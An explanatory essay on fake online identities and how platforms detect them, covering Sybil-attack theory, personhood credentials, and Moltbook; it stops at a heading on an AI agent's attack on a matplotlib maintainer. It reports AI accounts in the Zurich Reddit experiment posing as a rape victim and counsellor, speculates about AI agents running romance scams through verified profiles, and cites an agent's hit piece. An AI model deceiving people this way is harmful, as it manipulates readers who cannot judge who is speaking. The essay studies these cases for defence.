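| 1,000 real union members posting an agreed slogan | Doesn't apply | Shouldn't apply, though the posts look coordinated |

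A platform may have other grounds for removing the nurse, such as a rule against spam. But if she posts at a normal rate and breaks no other rule, the platform has little reason to investigate her.

### Douceur's argument

To enforce a rule against coordination, a platform has to know which accounts belong to the same party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that this is practically impossible in a large network unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party.

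Douceur considers a computer that exchanges messages with strangers over a network and has no other information about them. Without a trusted authority, the computer can test the strangers or rely on other participants to vouch for them.

Two strangers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something one of them could not do alone. For example, a computer checking them could send each a hard puzzle and demand both answers within the time one ordinary machine needs to solve one. But the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore present ρ identities (rounded down). Someone with the computing power of 1,000 old laptops can pass as 1,000 people who each own an old laptop.

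The tests must also happen at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzles for any number of identities, one after another.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the system accepts any newcomer for whom q existing identities vouch. Once an attacker controls q identities, they can vouch for as many more as the attacker likes. Even an attacker who can afford only one identity at a time can exploit honest participants who don't coordinate their tests. The attacker presents a different identity to each group of q participants, and each group vouches for the one it tested. With C honest participants, this gives

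g = ⌊C / q⌋

identities. If there are 10,000 honest participants and the system asks for 100 vouchers, the attacker gets 100 identities.

A system could keep out invented identities only if all participants had nearly equal resources, the whole system tested every identity at the same time, and each identity needed more people to vouch for it than there were attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

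The company that runs a social platform isn't the kind of authority Douceur means, because it usually doesn't know which accounts share an owner. Most of its requirements are resource tests, such as a badge fee or a phone code. At $3 a month each, someone can hold 1,000 badges for $3,000 a month, though they have to keep paying for all of them at once. A phone code is checked only once, so if the platform doesn't keep a record of the number, someone can use one phone to open many accounts, one after another.

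Douceur also warns that a system may rely on an authority without its designers realising it. A system that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses, and a change in their practice can undermine it. Similarly, a limit of one account per phone number is only as reliable as the phone companies' control over numbers.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by the remedy they proposed. About half recommended certification by an authority or offered no remedy. Personhood credentials, which limit how many identities each person can obtain, are a recent form of certification. Douceur's argument concerns whether a system can tell strangers apart when it admits them, so it leaves room for an approach that uses the evidence they leave once they start using their accounts.

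### Finding fakes through their connections

Some detectors look at how accounts link to one another. They assume that an operator can link fake accounts together freely but has to persuade a real person to accept each link to a real account. A simple version works as follows:

1. Draw a network in which two accounts are linked if both agreed to connect. One-way follows don't count, because anyone can follow a celebrity.
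2. Choose some accounts that staff know to be real, and give them a fixed quantity of "trust".
3. In each round, let every account divide its trust equally among its neighbours.
4. Stop after a few rounds, once the trust has spread through most of the real accounts.
5. Divide each account's trust by its number of links, and review the accounts with the lowest scores.

Suppose a network has 10,000 real accounts and 1,000 fakes, each with 20 links, and the trust has already spread evenly over the real accounts. The table shows what happens over the next ten rounds.

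| Links between real and fake accounts | Trust that reaches the fakes | Average fake's score, compared with a real account's |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | About one fortieth |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | About 96% |

With 50 links, the fakes stand out. Registering another 9,000 fakes wouldn't help the operator, because they would share the same small amount of trust. The detector has to stop early, though, because trust would otherwise keep spreading across the 50 links until every account had the same score.

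The method fails with 5,000 links. Each fake then needs only five real friends, which is not many on a platform where people accept requests from strangers. The method also gives low scores to real people with few outside links, such as newcomers or members of a small language community. It can't detect Wrenfield if he is his inventor's only account and has 20 real friends, because his position in the network is then like a real user's.

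### Counting accounts with generated faces

In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) studied 1,420 Twitter accounts whose profile pictures came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. The largest group, 1,066 accounts, reposted messages from the same set of accounts, including those of Elon Musk and Fox News. Another 246 posted forged screenshots of Musk's account to lure people to scam websites. A group of 67 used ChatGPT to write replies. Fifty-five of the 1,420 accounts had bought blue badges, including 44 of the 67 that used ChatGPT.

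The large group fits the network detector's assumption quite well, since its accounts averaged about ten followers. By December 2023, Twitter had suspended all of them, but only 14.9% of the others. That may be because a thousand accounts doing the same thing are easier to spot, although the researchers did not have access to Twitter's reasons.

To estimate how common such accounts were, Yang and colleagues used a quirk of GANs, which put the eyes in the same place in every picture. They scaled each profile picture to a width and height of 1 and located the left eye, L, and the right eye, R. They then calculated

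G = (‖L − L_GAN‖ + ‖R − R_GAN‖) / (2√2)

where L_GAN and R_GAN are the average eye positions in 10,000 generated faces. A picture with no detectable face, or more than one, gets a score of 1. Scores close to 0 mean that the eyes are where a GAN would put them. A threshold of 0.02 caught 99.4% of the known fakes. That figure is probably flattering, because eye position was one of the clues that the researchers had used to identify those fakes in the first place.

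The researchers applied the threshold to 254,275 accounts that had posted on 1 June 2023, and it flagged 1,181. Two of them then examined each flagged picture and agreed that 54 were highly likely to be generated and another 59 were at least likely. The prevalence was therefore between 0.021% and 0.044%, which would mean roughly 8,500 to 17,900 accounts active on a typical day. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures by other methods and found a similar prevalence of 0.052%.

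Yang and colleagues call their range a lower bound because they may have missed some fakes. But the upper figure is a lower bound only if the 59 less certain pictures were generated, and the researchers found no definitive evidence that they were. Both studies are also out of date, because newer image generators don't share the quirk. An account for an invented person can also use a picture without a face, such as one of a cat.

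### Real people whom detectors flag

Bot detectors are often criticized for flagging real people, and the eye test shows why this happens. Fakes were so rare that most of the accounts it flagged were probably genuine, as with the registry check on borrowers. A platform that suspended all 1,181 flagged accounts would have removed more than 1,000 genuine ones because of where the eyes were in an ordinary photograph.

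Yang and colleagues accept that the test can't distinguish generated faces from real ones. They used it only to reduce the number of pictures people had to examine, then looked for defects such as an earring that merged into an ear. They also caution that a mismatch between someone's name and their apparent gender or ethnicity is an inaccurate and possibly biased clue. Manual inspection works well for a study of 1,181 pictures, but it would be expensive for a platform with hundreds of millions of accounts.

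Another difficulty is that bot detectors look for automation, not invented identities. A weather service that posts automatically under its own name is a bot, but it doesn't deceive anyone. BotometerLite, a widely used detector that Yang and Menczer helped develop, labelled 75.2% of the 1,420 accounts as likely bots. Some of the rest may have been errors, and others may have been invented people whose accounts a human ran by hand.

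Yang and colleagues conclude that a suspicious account is hard to judge on its own, and that the task is easier when several accounts share similar pictures, follow one another or repost the same things. But outsiders need data to make such comparisons, and Twitter (now X) closed its free data service soon after the team collected its sample. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data. National regulators, who advise the Commission through a joint board, considered the plan insufficient.

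### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the generic condition, AI models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that the chosen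 reply was not harmful.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Trained on past deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded deleted posts. This could bias the results if people who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts. But that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the overall rate would have been 6% or 7%, more than twice the baseline.

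Some of the accounts had invented life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers did not compare comments that used such a story with comments that didn't, so it is unclear how much the stories helped.

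The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. One moderator argued that they had also broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation, because the accounts claimed to be people with experiences that the software never had. Yang and colleagues use "impersonation" in a similar way, for accounts that portray people who don't exist. But the Reddit accounts didn't copy any particular counsellor or Black man, so nobody could have complained that an account was using their name. The accounts deceived their readers. Some readers presumably gave the comments more weight because they believed a counsellor had written them, even without knowing the counsellor's legal name.

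A rule against coordination fits the case only a little better. One team ran all the accounts, but it chose a single reply for each post, so the accounts didn't need to repeat or support one another. They also earned more than 10,000 "karma" points, Reddit's measure of reputation, mostly by writing comments that people liked. On a platform with friend links, fake accounts that can do this should fairly easily make the five real friends needed to defeat the network detector.

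The researchers write that forum members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, though some may have had suspicions and kept quiet. Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling their owners, according to a 404 Media report that Administrata reposted. The report doesn't explain what set off the filters, so they may not have recognised the text as AI-generated.

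Moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish the results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

### The fraudulent Claude accounts

People can also use invented customers to obtain a service that the provider would refuse them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. The companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic forbade this in its terms and did not sell access to Claude in China.

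MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The average was only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach through legitimate use. Many of the requests were also ordinary, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

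Anthropic then looked at what the accounts had in common. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, which it says led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

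Banning accounts one at a time did little good. The companies bought access through resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic has since strengthened its checks on people who apply for educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters used most. These checks should make each replacement harder to obtain, as Douceur's resource tests do.

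### How far language models weaken the signals

Language models probably weaken text-based detection more than other kinds. Older networks of fake accounts often repeated the same sentences, so a simple search could connect them. Yang and colleagues found the accounts that used ChatGPT only because some had posted phrases such as "as an AI language model", which a more careful operator would have removed. The Zurich accounts answered each post with a new reply, written as whatever character suited the argument.

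Text can still expose a group of accounts if their operator needs the same thing many times. The AI companies could have had a model reword every prompt to Claude, but their accounts would still have concentrated on coding and a few other abilities the companies wanted to copy.

Posting times are a less reliable sign of a fake account than they were, because a program can easily wait before posting. The Zurich team, for example, added random delays to its replies. Payment methods and internet addresses should remain more reliable, because a language model's writing ability doesn't help an operator obtain 20,000 bank cards. Resellers weaken even this evidence by pooling many customers behind the same accounts. These judgements rest on a few cases, none of which includes a measurement of how much accuracy detectors lost when fake accounts began to use language models.

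People outside the platforms may find it increasingly hard to recognise invented accounts. Forum members and most academics can see what an account posts and when, but only the company can see how its owner paid and where they connected from. The public would then have to trust the company's judgement about which accounts belong together. Anthropic, for example, does not report how many honest customers its methods wrongly flagged.

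Such errors are likely because honest people share details too. Students in a hall of residence may use the same internet address, and a family may use the same bank card. A company, like the Social Security Administration, has reason to keep its matching methods from fraudsters. If it removes a student's account along with a neighbour's 30 fakes, the student may therefore never learn that the hall's shared internet connection was the reason.

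## Credentials that limit each person to one identity

By Douceur's argument, the only practical way to stop somebody from posing as a thousand people is for a trusted authority to give each person only one identity. Such schemes check that an applicant is a person who hasn't already enrolled, rather than that they are who they claim to be.

Checking whether someone has already enrolled doesn't require a name. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, distinguishes identity, the attributes that set people apart, from personhood, which everybody has and can lose only through death or permanent incapacity. Schemes that check only personhood limit how many identities someone can invent, but they don't detect invented ones. Someone could therefore enrol honestly and go on posting as Tobias Wrenfield, the invented surveyor who complains about bus fares, but couldn't enrol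 again to create a neighbour who agrees with him.

To enforce the limit, India's Aadhaar and the company World compare each applicant's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled. Ford proposes gathering people in person at the same time instead. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that also protects its holder's privacy, and whose issuer could rely on biometrics, official documents or people who vouch for one another.

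### Searching everyone already enrolled

UIDAI, the authority that runs India's national identity scheme, Aadhaar, reported about 1.34 billion live holders in March 2026. Digital India, a government website, gave the same figure in August, along with more than 170 billion completed authentications. Enrolment is much harder than authentication because UIDAI has to compare the applicant with everyone already enrolled. Biometric Update's *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification* describes a new system for this comparison, for which UIDAI developed its own fingerprint, face and iris matching.

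World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded in 2019, scans people's irises with a spherical camera called the Orb, which turns each iris into a string of bits. A server then compares this string with those of everyone verified earlier, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a copy of part of World's white paper. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the company's figure of about 17.9 million sign-ups, just over 1% of Aadhaar's total.

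### False matches in a large database

Suppose that N people have enrolled and that the system wrongly matches any two different people with probability f. A new, honest applicant then faces an average of

N × f

false matches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^N

which is close to N × f when N × f is small. The table shows the results for a billion people.

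| False match rate f | One-to-one check: chance that a stranger passes | Search: average false matches per new applicant | Search: chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

A matcher that accepts one stranger in a million is excellent for unlocking a phone, but it would be useless for enrolling the billionth person, because it would wrongly match them to about 1,000 others. To keep the chance of wrongly refusing that person to 1%, the false match rate f has to be about 10⁻¹¹.

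The last column is correct only if the comparisons are independent, but the average in the third column holds either way. If false matches are concentrated among certain people, such as those with poor scans, the system refuses fewer applicants in total but refuses those people repeatedly.

Even a 1% chance of a false match for the last applicant means many false matches overall. Earlier applicants are checked against smaller databases, so the total is about N²f/2, where N is the number of people enrolled and f is the false match rate per comparison. For a billion people and f = 10⁻¹¹, that is about five million false matches.

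Aadhaar's record is close to this. UIDAI tested its system when 84 million people had enrolled and found that it wrongly matched about 0.058% of people who weren't in the database to someone who was. Mathews, in *biometric identification*, an analysis from India's Centre for Internet and Society, used the formula above to calculate that f was about 6.9 × 10⁻¹². That was almost six times the rate implied by the equipment's specifications, although Mathews had to infer UIDAI's matching rule to make the comparison.

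Mathews forecast about 4.9 million mistaken matches by the time 1.2 billion people had enrolled. Among the first 100 million people, only about 6% of matches would be mistaken, and the rest would be people trying to enrol twice. Among the last 100 million, 61% would be mistaken. A match is therefore fairly good evidence of cheating when a scheme is new, but later most matches involve honest people.

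If the false match rate per comparison, f, has not changed, a new applicant has about a 0.9% chance of being falsely matched to one of today's 1.34 billion holders. Staff can review such cases by hand. Deccan Herald reported in 2012 that UIDAI expected about 570 reviews a day for a million enrolments. At 0.9%, the same number of enrolments would require about 9,000 reviews a day, though UIDAI has since changed its technology and enrols far fewer new people.

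The search also misses some duplicates. UIDAI (2012) put the share at 0.035%, so if a million people tried to enrol twice, about 350 would succeed. The system could not identify 0.14% of the population because their biometrics were too poor, and staff checked those people manually. CAG of India, the national auditor, later found that UIDAI had sometimes issued numbers to different residents with the same biometric data, which suggests the system was less reliable in use than in the test.

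### Stricter thresholds and two eyes

The calculation so far treats f as fixed, but an operator can choose a stricter threshold as the database grows. Daugman's *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* explains why this works unusually well for irises. The codes of two different eyes disagree on about half of their 2,048 bits, much as two series of coin tosses would. Many of the bits are related, so a code contains only about as much randomness as 245 tosses, but that still makes close agreement between different eyes extremely rare.

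If the system declares a match when at most 33% of the bits disagree, the false match rate f is about one in three million. At 28%, Daugman's theory predicts one in 92 billion, and NIST measured one in 40 billion in a test with 1.2 trillion comparisons. Lowering f by a factor of 10,000 less than doubles the rate at which the system fails to recognise someone it has seen before.

The University of Cambridge page on Daugman's algorithm, *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, warns against multiplying a quoted false match rate by the size of the database. The multiplication is correct, though, if the threshold stays fixed. Even at a false match rate of one in 40 billion, a newcomer to a database that holds one eye from each of a billion people has a 2.5% chance of a false match, so a scheme of that size needs an even stricter threshold or a scan of each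 person's second eye.

Daugman also sets a harder goal, which is that no two people in the whole population should match. N people make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a false match somewhere becomes more likely than not once N reaches about

√(1.386 / f)

If the probability that two different people falsely match is f = 10⁻⁶, a group of only 1,177 people has about a 50% chance of containing at least one false match. For a face recognition system with f = 10⁻³, a group of 38 is enough. Daugman calculates that using both eyes, with a 29% threshold for each, would reduce f to about 10⁻²⁰, which would raise the group size to about 12 billion.

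World also uses both eyes, so it needs a rule for combining the results. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, another part of the copied white paper, compares declaring a match when either eye matches with declaring one only when both do. The table uses its most cautious estimate for a single eye, a false match rate of 10⁻⁶ and a 0.5% chance of failing to recognise the same eye again. It assumes that errors in the two eyes are independent.

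| Rule for declaring a match | Honest applicant wrongly matched, 1 million enrolled | Honest applicant wrongly matched, 1 billion enrolled | Repeat applicant missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye | 86% | Almost 100% | 0.0025% |
| Both eyes | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1% |

World's white paper concludes that a scheme for billions of people must require both eyes. This makes the search about 400 times as likely to miss someone enrolling twice. A larger database increases the risk to honest applicants but doesn't change a cheat's chance of success, because only the cheat's own earlier record can expose them. World says its actual performance is close to that of a much better system, which would miss about 0.03% of repeat applicants by the same calculation.

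None of these figures covers an artificial iris, which should pass the search because it resembles no one in the database. The Orb therefore also needs a liveness test, and the operator has to make sure nobody has tampered with the device. Ford points out that somebody could add invented people through any registration device or any official who runs one.

### Gathering everyone at the same moment

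Ford's alternative, the "pseudonym party", needs no database of bodies. It relies on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time:

1. People who want a token gather in an enclosed area, such as a hall or a fenced-off part of a park.
2. At a fixed deadline, the organisers close the entrances.
3. People leave one at a time, and an organiser scans one code from each.
4. The organisers publish the list of codes. Anyone who watched or filmed the event can check that the list is no longer than the number of people who were there.

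Each code is a random number that gives its holder one token, valid until the next event. Nobody has to show a document, and attendees can wear masks.

Events in different towns have to close their doors at exactly the same time, or someone could attend two. Noon in one country is 3 a.m. in another, so Ford suggests varying the hour from one round of events to the next. The alternative is to divide the world into about three regions with separate deadlines, but then some people near a border could collect two tokens.

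The organisers could also invent attendees, or fake a video of an event that never happened. Ford would discourage this by secretly choosing volunteers from other towns to attend and report afterwards. Corrupt organisers would then have to bribe almost every stranger who came, since any of them might be a witness.

This gives outsiders a check that the biometric schemes lack, because anyone can count the people in a hall but outsiders can't count the people in World's database. However, everyone has to attend repeatedly. Ford concludes that these gatherings are the only plausible way to meet four goals: inclusion, equality, security and privacy. The analysis is informal, though, and Ford chose the goals as well as proposing the method.

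### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. An issuer, which might be a government, a charity or a company, must give each person at most one. The holder must be able to use it with many services under a different pseudonym for each, without the services or the issuer being able to link the pseudonyms.

Adler and colleagues sketch how this could work with existing cryptography. At enrolment, the person's phone creates a public key and a private key, k. The issuer checks that the person has no credential yet and adds their public key to a list. The private key never leaves the phone.

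When the holder opens an account with a service, s, the phone calculates a number called a nullifier:

n = H(k, s)

H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends n to the service with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the service that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. This proof shows that n comes from a private key that matches a public key on the list, without revealing which one.

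Suppose Wrenfield's inventor joins a gardening forum and the phone produces the nullifier 4471 (a real one would be far longer). If the inventor tries to open a second account there, the same k and s produce 4471 again, and the forum refuses it. A newspaper's website has a different s, so the phone might produce 9026 there. The forum and the newspaper can compare their records, but without k they can't tell that 4471 and 9026 came from the same phone. Neither can the issuer, which never had k.

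The key has to be long and random. If the phone used the holder's nine-digit Social Security number as k, the forum could try each of the billion possibilities until one gave 4471.

World uses the same idea. Its software derives each nullifier from the user, the service and the action, so a service can allow one vote per person in each poll. According to documentation from when the project was called Worldcoin, even colluding applications can't link a person's nullifiers.

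The protection covers only the credential. If the inventor gives the forum and the newspaper the same email address, or visits both with the same unusual browser, the two sites can still tell that they are dealing with the same person.

Lost phones create a harder problem, because an issuer that keeps no record of which key belongs to whom can't cancel the lost key, and a replacement leaves one person with two working credentials. Keeping a record would let the issuer cancel the key, but it would then hold more information about its users. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire quickly enough that the duplicate doesn't matter much.

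### Several issuers and corrupt ones

The limit is one credential per person *per issuer*, so a forum that accepts credentials from three issuers may end up with three accounts for one person. Adler and colleagues prefer this to a single worldwide issuer because people who distrust one organisation can go to another, and three accounts do much less harm than a thousand. A service could reduce the overlap by choosing issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each accept only their own residents.

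Having more issuers also creates more opportunities to cheat. A corrupt issuer could invent 10,000 people, add a public key for each to its list, and keep the private keys. Each key would pass every check, because the services verify only that it is on the list.

An issuer's list can contain invented people, just as a credit bureau's files can contain invented borrowers. The privacy rules make them harder to detect, because the list has no names and an outsider can't contact the people on it to check that they exist. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, and services can stop accepting credentials from an issuer they no longer trust. An auditor would probably have to watch enrolments as they happened, much as Ford's secret witnesses would.

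### Theft, sale and rental

A thief who steals a credential can use it until it expires or its owner cancels it. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials either to expire or to require regular checks that the original holder still has them. Ford's tokens expire at each new event.

Expiry does little to stop people from selling credentials, because a willing seller can turn up for each renewal and collect another payment. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people prove their personhood to a service and then hand the account to software. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

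The limit should make credentials more expensive than solved puzzles. One person can solve puzzles all day but can supply only one account per service and issuer, so an operator who wants 1,000 accounts on a forum with one accepted issuer has to pay 1,000 people. Adler and colleagues argue that people will also want a high price for their only credential. That is plausible for people who use the credential every day, but someone with no other use for it might accept very little. Adler and colleagues have no evidence from an actual market.

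Recovery procedures might discourage people from buying credentials. Suppose a student sells her credential for $50 and reports it lost the next morning. The issuer cancels it and gives her a new one, and the buyer has wasted $50. Buyers who expect this will pay less, or pay by the day. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that World added account recovery in April 2026. This may have made its credentials harder to sell, besides helping users keep them.

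Unlinkable pseudonyms also help hide the rental of credentials, because the issuer can't see that somebody is using 1,000 of them from one office in one afternoon. A service can still notice that the accounts share an internet address, so platforms would need to keep looking for coordinated accounts.

### Coercion

Someone may also hand over a token because an employer or a violent partner demands it. Ford borrows a defence from research on electronic voting. Each person at a gathering enters a private booth, without a phone or camera, where a machine prints one real token and several fakes. Only the holder knows which is real, and they can't prove it to anyone else. They can give a fake to anyone who threatens or bribes them and vote secretly with the real one. If it isn't safe to carry the real token out, they can use it in the booth to assign their vote to somebody they trust.

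The defence works because a vote cast with a fake token looks like any other vote but doesn't count. It is less useful for opening accounts, since a buyer can see immediately whether a token opened one. A forum could let fake tokens open accounts and then secretly ignore likes from those accounts, but the accounts could still post. Ford was also still developing the printing machine in 2020.

Adler and colleagues' two requirements include nothing comparable. An employer who can make staff unlock their phones can use their credentials.

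### Exclusion, privacy and power

Every method of counting people leaves some out. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, so a credential that requires one excludes them. Almost everyone has fingerprints or irises, but manual work wears fingerprints down and accidents destroy eyes. Gatherings where people collect tokens at a set time exclude prisoners and anyone who has to work then. Ford suggests that absent workers could agree to location tracking during the event to prove that they weren't collecting a token elsewhere.

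Adler and colleagues' main reply is to have several issuers that use different methods, and to make the credential optional. But people may have little real choice about getting a credential if most services come to expect one. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers might dismiss people who post without a credential, and that a hostile government could silence its critics by denying them one.

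The main privacy objection to the biometric schemes is that checking for duplicates requires somebody to keep data on every enrolled person. People can't replace their irises after a leak as they would a password. World's response is to use multi-party computation, which Biometric Update describes as a way to find out whether a piece of data is unique without learning anything else about it. The technique generally divides the data among several organisations so that none of them can read it alone. This protects people if one organisation suffers a breach, but not if enough of them cooperate.

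A dishonest service could also trick users into uploading a passport by telling them they need to renew their credential. People who renew often may not find the request strange.

The concern about power applies to all the designs, because an issuer can decide who takes part and a large platform can decide which issuers matter. The credential also makes a ban much harder to escape. If a platform mistakenly removes a student's account along with a neighbour's 30 fakes, she can usually open another. But if the platform requires a credential from a single issuer, her next attempt produces the same nullifier and the platform refuses her. Other services can't see the ban, which limits the damage, but she needs a working appeal far more than she would without the credential requirement.

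Some people who propose these credentials have an interest in them. Adler and several co-authors worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, and they thank an employee of Tools for Humanity, the company that developed World ID. They disclose that Altman co-founded both Tools for Humanity and OpenAI, and say they don't endorse any particular system.

### Adoption and legal limits

Aadhaar shows that a government can enrol more than a billion people, but Indians enrolled partly because they needed it for subsidies and public services. India's Supreme Court has limited how far businesses can rely on it. Adler and colleagues cite the court's ruling that banks may not require Aadhaar details from people opening an account.

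World has grown much more slowly than it hoped. It had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had scanned about 12 million people when it launched in the United States that April, and that its chief executive wanted to scan billions. It added about eight million people in the 15 months to April 2026, and at that rate it would need more than 150 years to reach a billion.

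The total number of World IDs also overstates how many people have been checked for uniqueness. According to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*, World's blockchain counted 26.1 million IDs in April 2025, but an Orb had scanned the holders of only 12.35 million. The other 13.75 million had not gone through a uniqueness check.

Governments have repeatedly restricted World's data collection, though some later lifted their restrictions. In January 2026, Biometric Update reported that World had begun scanning people in Rome while its work in another country was failing.

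Businesses have shown more interest. Axios reports that Tinder is extending to the United States a Japanese trial that lets users show that a real person is behind a profile. It also reports that World is offering musicians a way to reserve tickets for verified people. Both are sensible uses of a uniqueness check. A ticket seller needs to know whether a fan has already bought 200 seats, but doesn't need the fan's name.

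### A real person with software at the keyboard

Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't forge these credentials, because it can't pass as a person offline or break the cryptography. Even if that remains true, it applies only to enrolment. Afterwards, the credential is data on a phone, and the holder can let software use it.

A person could verify a dating profile and then have an AI agent run a romance scam through it. The site would correctly record that one real, unique person opened the account. Limiting each person to one profile would make the scam less profitable and a ban hard to evade, but the recipient would still be talking to software. The site could ask the account holder to prove their presence again, but that would only show that they were there at that moment, not who wrote the messages between checks.

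Some holders will openly let AI agents act for them, and World itself now offers verified people a tool for this, according to Biometric Update. For sites that want to forbid it, Adler and colleagues suggest watching for accounts that are active at all hours. That test would not flag an agent that replies only during waking hours, or its owner's credential.

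## AI agents acting under invented names

Some AI agents use a person's account or credential. Others have their own accounts, often under invented names. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation that it acts for and that can be held responsible for it. Someone who identifies the novelist behind a pen name has found both the author and the person to sue. When an agent writes from its own account, the author is a program, so readers have to find the principal separately.

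### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in early 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit but meant only for AI agents. They post, comment, vote and earn "karma" points. Its founder said that AI had written all of the site's code. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the computer security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found within minutes that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database.

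The database listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents each. This is only an average, and most owners may have had one agent while a few had hundreds of thousands. The 17,000 owners are also a count of accounts, not people. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that joining required only an unverified account on X, so one person could appear as several owners. Moltbook showed the owner's X name on an agent's profile, but that owner might also be an invented person.

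Wiz's report covers three largely unrelated weaknesses. One was that the secret keys agents used to log in were exposed. With the key belonging to KingMolt, an agent with more than 500,000 karma points, an intruder could have posted as KingMolt, and Moltbook would have accepted the posts as genuine. This would have been ordinary impersonation, since KingMolt has an owner who could complain, and better protection of the keys would have prevented it. For a few hours an intruder wouldn't even have needed a key, because Wiz could edit an existing post directly.

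Unlimited registration was a separate problem that someone could exploit without stealing a key. Moltbook set no limit on how quickly someone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. Each would have had its own key and been the rightful holder of its own name. Someone with 1,000 agents could have voted 1,000 times for the same post. Douceur's argument about easily created identities applies here in its simplest form, because registering another agent took almost no effort. Wiz suggests that the lack of limits reflects how new such sites are "rather than a flaw", but that seems generous because votes determine reputation on Moltbook.

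Moltbook also had no way to check that a poster was an AI agent. A person could write a post by hand and submit it as an agent's. Most websites have the opposite problem of checking that a poster is human, which may be easier to solve. Moltbook could set newcomers a task that only software can finish in time, but a person could use software to pass the test and then write the posts themselves.

Wiz concludes that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of agents to owners supports the claim about fleets, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts, since one owner's 88 agents might all have been running unattended. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the site's activity came from people posing as bots, but says it is unclear whether this includes people who told a real agent what to post.

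Moltbook fixed the security flaws in its database about three hours after Wiz first contacted it on 31 January 2026. The repairs in Wiz's timeline all concern database access and addressed the impersonation problem. None limited registration or checked whether posters were software.

The site kept running. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026, revised in October) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. That is about 12% of the number registered by the end of January, so most registered agents probably did little or nothing.

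Garcia describes Moltbook as populated exclusively by AI agents and finds that their collective behaviour resembles that of people on forums. For example, activity is very uneven, and attention to a post fades over time. One difference is that upvotes increase less than proportionally with the size of a discussion. The similarities would be less surprising if people wrote or dictated many of the posts, and Moltbook had no check that would let researchers rule this out.

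### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

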